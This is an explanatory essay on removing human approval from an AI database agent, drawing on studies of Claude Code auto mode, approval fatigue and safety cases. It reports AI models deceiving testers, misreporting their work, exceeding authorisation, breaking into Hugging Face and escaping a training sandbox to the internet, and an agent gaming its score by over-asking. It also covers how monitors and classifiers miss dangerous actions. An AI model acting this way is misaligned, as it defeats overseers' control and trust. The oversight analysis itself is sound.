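To tell a removed cause from a hidden symptom, the engineers can take away the protection in a sandbox, bring back the original circumstances and let the agent keep learning. The results might look like this:

| Deletions in 100 sandbox runs | Symptom hidden | Cause removed |
|---|---|---|
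| Original case, new guardrail on | 0 | 0 |
| Original case, new guardrail off | 91 | 3 |
| Guardrail off, with the old note's wording in the disk alert | 94 | 5 |
| Guardrail off, after four more weekly updates | 93 | 4 |

An ordinary regression test would check only the first row, which is the same for both agents. A pattern in between is also possible. If the agent deletes the table 3 times without the old wording and 80 times with it, it has learned from the repair to behave well only when nothing reminds it of the rule.

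Hiding a symptom can still be right for a while, because a guardrail that reliably blocks the deletion protects the finance department's table while the engineers work on the cause. But the company should record that the agent would still delete the table without the guardrail. Otherwise someone may later relax the guardrail because the company hasn't had to restore a table for months.

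## Deciding which actions no longer need a person's approval

Once the database company has fixed the 60-day rule and gone several months without having to restore a table, it will want to stop asking its engineer to approve 500 deletions a day. It should first find out what her approval achieves.

A person who approves an agent's database deletions does more than stop the bad ones. She sometimes knows things the agent doesn't, such as which table the finance department needs. Her rejections show how often the agent proposes something dangerous. If a deletion turns out badly, she is responsible for the decision and can explain it. A guardrail only stops bad deletions, so a company that replaced her with one would also have to give the agent the missing information, keep reviewing a sample of deletions, and name someone responsible for the deletions nobody reviews.

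### How much people catch

People supervise agents less closely as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length that only 1 turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

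Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This suits programming, where people can test the result before using it, but is less suitable for deletions, because an agent can delete a database table before anyone can interrupt.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only 1 in 1,000 were dangerous. To measure how careful reviewers are, someone has to plant dangerous requests and count how many the reviewers stop.

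Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a programming session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They had less to lose than the database engineer because they weren't working on their own projects, but she has far more requests to get through.

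People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. They probably reject many of those plans because of taste rather than danger. It would still be worth testing whether the database engineer catches more mistakes by reviewing a plan for the day's deletions than by reviewing 500 commands.

### Claude Code's auto mode

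Anthropic has replaced most of these approvals with software. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In October, it announced the same default for most Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions auto mode checks. Reading and searching files need no check, because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder also go unchecked, because programmers can review and undo them. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a language model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it.

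The classifier first applies a fast yes-or-no filter, which Anthropic instructs to block an action when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again, this time reasoning in writing. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

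Anthropic measured the error rates before the launch:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Filter and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks allowed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true rate behind the 17% figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The database agent's monitor could make the same mistake by treating an instruction to free disk space as permission to delete a particular table.

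The written reasoning makes sense for a programmer who doesn't want interruptions, but the database company might do better without it. If the fast filter had the same error rates on deletions, it would wrongly flag about 43 of the 500 deletions a day, and the engineer could spend 11 minutes on each. The filter alone would miss 6.6% of dangerous actions, compared with 17% with the written reasoning.

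Auto mode did much better than people in the test with planted commands, blocking 89% of the commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This second comparison is weaker because a model graded the harm and the people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

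Attack tests also gave good results. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against successful attacks shared by Apollo Research, its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack the agent through material it read, and every attempt failed. But these attempts repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, so the result only rules out success rates above about 4% on new scenarios. Even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds.

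Other companies are making the same change. Cursor reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. These figures measure convenience for users, not how many dangerous actions the classifier allows.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and the database agent's deletions are such changes. But this advice helps only if the reviewer catches far more than the testers did.

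### A procedure for each class of action

The company shouldn't make a single decision about the whole agent, because a rebuilt index and a deleted table carry such different risks. For each class of action, it could proceed as follows:

1. Define the class so that software can enforce it. The scaffold can check whether the 100-day hold covers a table, but not whether the table is "unimportant".
2. Measure the person. Engineers put two fake dangerous requests a day into the approval queue, with no real command behind them. After 50 days they have 100 cases. The engineer should know that the company does this, but not when.
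3. Measure the safeguards on the same cases, and use the agent's record to bound how often it proposes something harmful.
4. Compare the results with each other and with the tolerable rate.
5. Hand over the reversible actions first, on a few servers at a time.
6. Decide in advance what will end the arrangement.

Step 4 compares the agent with both the person it replaces and the limit on harm, since it can be safer than the person and still not be safe enough. If p is the chance that a proposed action is harmful and r is the share of harmful actions that the person or safeguard catches, the chance that a proposed action is harmful and gets through is p × (1 − r). When the safeguard catches a larger share than the person, relying on her approval instead lets more harmful actions through. If neither meets the limit, the company has to make the action itself less dangerous.

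Reversible actions are the first to stop needing approval because engineers can undo the agent's mistakes while it collects thousands of results. That record doesn't necessarily predict how the agent will handle irreversible actions, since an agent that is careless with database tables it can restore may or may not be careful with others.

The approval requirement for the database agent could return automatically if the agent loses an essential record, if the sequential test of its failure rate raises an alarm, if the monitor stops working, or if the monitor's recall on planted cases falls below 85%. The requirement should return on all forty servers at once, and only a person should be able to lift it. This works only if somebody is available to handle 500 approval requests the next morning, so the company should have an engineer review some deletions every day to stay in practice.

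Updates can also reopen the decision:

| Change | Deletions the company can reverse | Deletions it can't reverse |
|---|---|---|
| A new note that an engineer has reviewed | Continue | Continue after the regression tests |
| Weekly weights within the agreed limits | Continue, with a staged release | Return to approval |
| A new tool, permission or type of database | Return to approval | Return to approval |
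| A changed guardrail or monitor | Repeat the planted cases | Return to approval until it passes them |

Under these rules, an agent that receives new weights every week never earns the right to make irreversible deletions alone.

### The numbers for the database agent

A week without failures still leaves room for 1 bad deletion in 1,170, or about 156 a year. A monitor that misses 10% of them would let through

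500 × 1/1,170 × 0.1 ≈ 0.043 a day

or up to one every 23 days. This just meets the company's limit for any permanent loss of data, which is one every 20 days. But the same evidence is all it has on essential records, where the limit is one loss a year, and there the result is about 16 times too high.

Keeping the engineer instead of the monitor wouldn't help if she caught only 13.6% of bad deletions, as the testers did, because about 135 a year could then get through. She would have to catch more than 90% to do better than the monitor.

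The company has four ways to reduce the 16 losses a year:

| Change | Example | Losses a year, at most | Needed to reach one a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower updates | Freeze the agent for a clean 60-day trial | 1.8 | A clean trial of 110 days |
| Narrower scope | Let the agent make 50 deletions a day alone | 1.6 | 32 a day |
| Delayed execution | Hold tables for 100 days, with staff noticing 95% of mistakes | 0.8 | Staff notice 94% |
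| Better monitoring | Raise recall to 99% | 1.6 | Recall of 99.4% |

Slower updates require the agent to stay frozen after the trial as well. A narrower scope works only if the chosen deletions are no riskier than average. Improving the monitor is difficult because showing a recall of 99.4% requires it to catch about 470 realistic planted cases without a miss.

The delay looks best, and its main drawback is the storage it needs. The company would have to keep tables for about 400 days to protect the annual tax table as well.

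In practice the company would combine these measures. Suppose the hold can cover 440 of the 500 daily deletions, while the other 60 have to be final, for instance because the law requires the company to erase the data. If the agent makes the 440 without approval, with the monitor and the hold in place, the company could lose up to 0.7 essential records a year. The engineer still reviews the other 60 and has eight minutes for each. To keep total losses within one a year, she has to catch about five in six of the bad deletions that the monitor misses among those 60. The company can use the planted requests to test whether eight minutes is enough.

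### When the safeguards fail together

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the monitor catches the agent's own mistakes as often as it catches the planted ones. If both rely on similar language models, they may share the same false belief, and the monitor may miss the mistakes it causes. If the monitor missed half of the agent's own mistakes, up to 78 bad deletions a year would get through, or about one every five days.

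The 10% is also an estimate. If recall were 83%, the figure would be about 27 a year. That recall is at the low end of the range consistent with 100 planted cases, and it is also what auto mode achieved on real actions.

Anthropic's tester study provides evidence that safeguards tend to fail on the same commands. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught only 6. The commands that auto mode missed were therefore harder for people to catch too, and adding the testers' review to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

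The hold is less likely to fail for the same reason, because it depends on someone noticing that the data is gone, not on anyone's opinion of the command. Other common causes can still make it fail. For example, if the agent deletes a table together with the report that uses it, nobody may notice that either is gone.

### When the agent should ask for help

A person can approve only the actions an agent asks about, instead of approving a whole class of actions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. About 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

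The agent was confident in its 60-day rule, so asking for help whenever it was unsure wouldn't have saved the finance department's table. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) study a rule that has the agent ask when a situation is unfamiliar, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*.

In one theoretical setting, an agent faces a long series of situations. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances, which is its chance of getting through the whole series without one. The agent gets no feedback on how risky its own actions were and learns only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

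Their first result is that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a person in a constant share of situations forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. Ordinary learning methods avoid this dilemma by trying everything and learning from mistakes, which an agent can't do when a single mistake is irreversible.

The second result gives conditions under which the agent can do better. The mentor's behaviour must be simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless. Similar situations must also call for similar actions, so that copying what the mentor did in a nearby case is almost as safe as asking again. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm learns a policy from the mentor's answers, but before taking an action it checks whether the mentor has taken that action in a similar enough situation, and asks if not. As the number of situations grows, both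 its regret and the share of situations in which it asks approach zero.

For the database agent, this would mean asking about the first quarterly table and every table unlike those the engineer has already ruled on. After a few months she might get five questions a day instead of 500. But each of the assumptions can fail:

- The agent has to recognise what makes situations similar. If it sees only a table's name, size and last use, the finance table looks just like hundreds of forgotten ones, and it won't ask.
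- The mentor has to be safe. The agent learns to match her, so if she approves dangerous deletions without reading them, it will make them too.
- Her answers have to stay correct. A table that nobody needed in March may feed a new report in June.
- The risk has to depend on the current situation and action. If the agent paused a backup on Monday, a deletion on Thursday is dangerous for a reason it may not see.

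The guarantee also concerns the very long run. If the company described tables by three features and divided each feature into ten ranges, it would have 1,000 kinds of table to learn about. With six features it would have a million, and at 500 deletions a day, seeing each kind once would take more than five years.

The agent also must not be able to gain by changing how often it asks for approval. Cursor's Composer learned to ask too many questions because asking protected it from a bad score. A penalty for each question would teach an agent to ask too few, so it is safer for the scaffold to apply the familiarity check and send the approval request.

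### Safety cases

A decision to remove approval rests on several claims at once, and any of them may stop being true. Safety-critical industries have long set out such claims, with the evidence for each, in safety cases like Waymo's. For the database agent's 440 reversible deletions a day, the safety case might rest on four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,170 deletions are wrong | A week without failures | The weights or notes change |
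| The monitor catches 90% of bad deletions | 90 of 100 planted cases flagged | The agent gets a new tool |
| Staff notice 95% of missing tables within 100 days | A drill in which they reported all 60 hidden tables | The hold gets shorter |
| The agent can't delete anything outside the hold | Attempts to do so with its credentials | Its permissions change |

Writing the argument down shows that the first claim expires every week. It also lets critics question specific points, such as whether the 60 tables in the drill included any that staff use only once a year.

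OpenAI now wants similar arguments for training its most advanced models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on such a model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as models grow, which makes it hard to keep the arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

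The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and keep automated graders from seeing its reasoning. They should also attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, keep records of the agents' work that nobody can alter, and have serious alarms pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, so they don't answer the database company's question.

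OpenAI's rules on responsibility would transfer more easily. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. Safety cases and incident responses should also count in the performance reviews of the managers in charge of training. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, the run should pause.

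*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that the foundations of safety cases for advanced AI need rethinking. A safety case can be well organised and still wrong. If the database company never thought of annual tables, it could have good evidence for all four of its claims, and the agent could still destroy the tax records.

### Autonomy withdrawn and withheld in 2026

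OpenAI twice restricted its most capable models in the second half of 2026. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped models in its research systems from doing any work that could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI later added a more restricted way to run code and assessed each type of work before allowing it again. In August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, while its largest planned run stayed on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence.

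OpenAI resumed work gradually and gave safety research priority. It kept much of the work involving its Astra models paused until it had moved that work to more secure systems. This is close to granting autonomy separately for each class of action, with the strictest conditions on the models most capable of cyberattacks.

The other withdrawal followed on 20 September, when a model in training used a mistake in the network settings to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the sandbox, as its *Securing our frontier model training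 environment* describes, and had its own models search for ways out. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

Eighteen minutes is quick for a training run, but the database agent would take about six irreversible actions in that time. Its alarms should therefore stop deletions without waiting for a person to look.

By November OpenAI had a central system, called Control Room, for controlling whether its models can run. The Russian news site The Insider reports in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* that the software running a model requests permission from Control Room before the model produces an answer. Once someone decides to stop a task, the model stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the most advanced research models can't run until it is working. Every research task in which a model acts as an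 agent must also have an approved safety case.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October for longer tasks with less human help, but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and didn't always accurately disclose what it had done. The model also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

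Both faults matter more as people approve less, because a person who reads only an agent's summary, instead of every command, depends on that summary being true. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of the models whose training OpenAI had paused, and that the company hopes to train the same base model further. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

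OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. By 1 December its leaders were proposing a similar rule for the whole industry, which would require companies to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek news site InfoCom, notes that the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce this. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any incident.

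### Learning from use, and who judges the evidence

One argument for giving agents some freedom early is that some failures appear only in real use. OpenAI found its long-running model's worst behaviors during limited internal use, after tests had missed them. Auto mode's most informative test set, the 52 dangerous actions, also came from Anthropic staff's real sessions.

David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who worked on safety transparency, thinks this approach guarantees failures because it fixes problems only after they appear. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where no single fault or human error should be able to cause a disaster. He cites the attack on Hugging Face and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

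Robinson is right about irreversible harm. Limited use is a good way to learn about deletions that a hold can reverse, but a bad way to learn whether the agent will leak customer data. His kill switch example also suggests a simple precaution, testing the withdrawal of autonomy before relying on it. The database company could do this during a quiet period by sending every deletion back to the engineer and checking that none goes through without her.

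Another objection is that developers shouldn't judge their own evidence. Anthropic designed the comparison that favours auto mode, although outsiders carried out parts of it. OpenAI decided for itself when its models were safe enough to resume training. Both companies know their systems better than anyone else does, but they also lose money while they wait.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models from inside the company. thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developer. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the evaluators' reports, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The evaluators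 can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they verify it independently, though they can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

The blogger welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Public claims are hard to check even when made in good faith. OpenAI wants to base its capability limits partly on how well a model predicts text, but according to InfoCom, OpenAI's published scores come from internal code that outsiders can't verify.

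The database company has the same conflict of interest on a smaller scale. The engineers who built the agent want it to succeed, and the one who approves its deletions would like to stop having to. Someone from another department, perhaps finance, could choose the planted cases, see every failure and have the power to veto ending the approvals.
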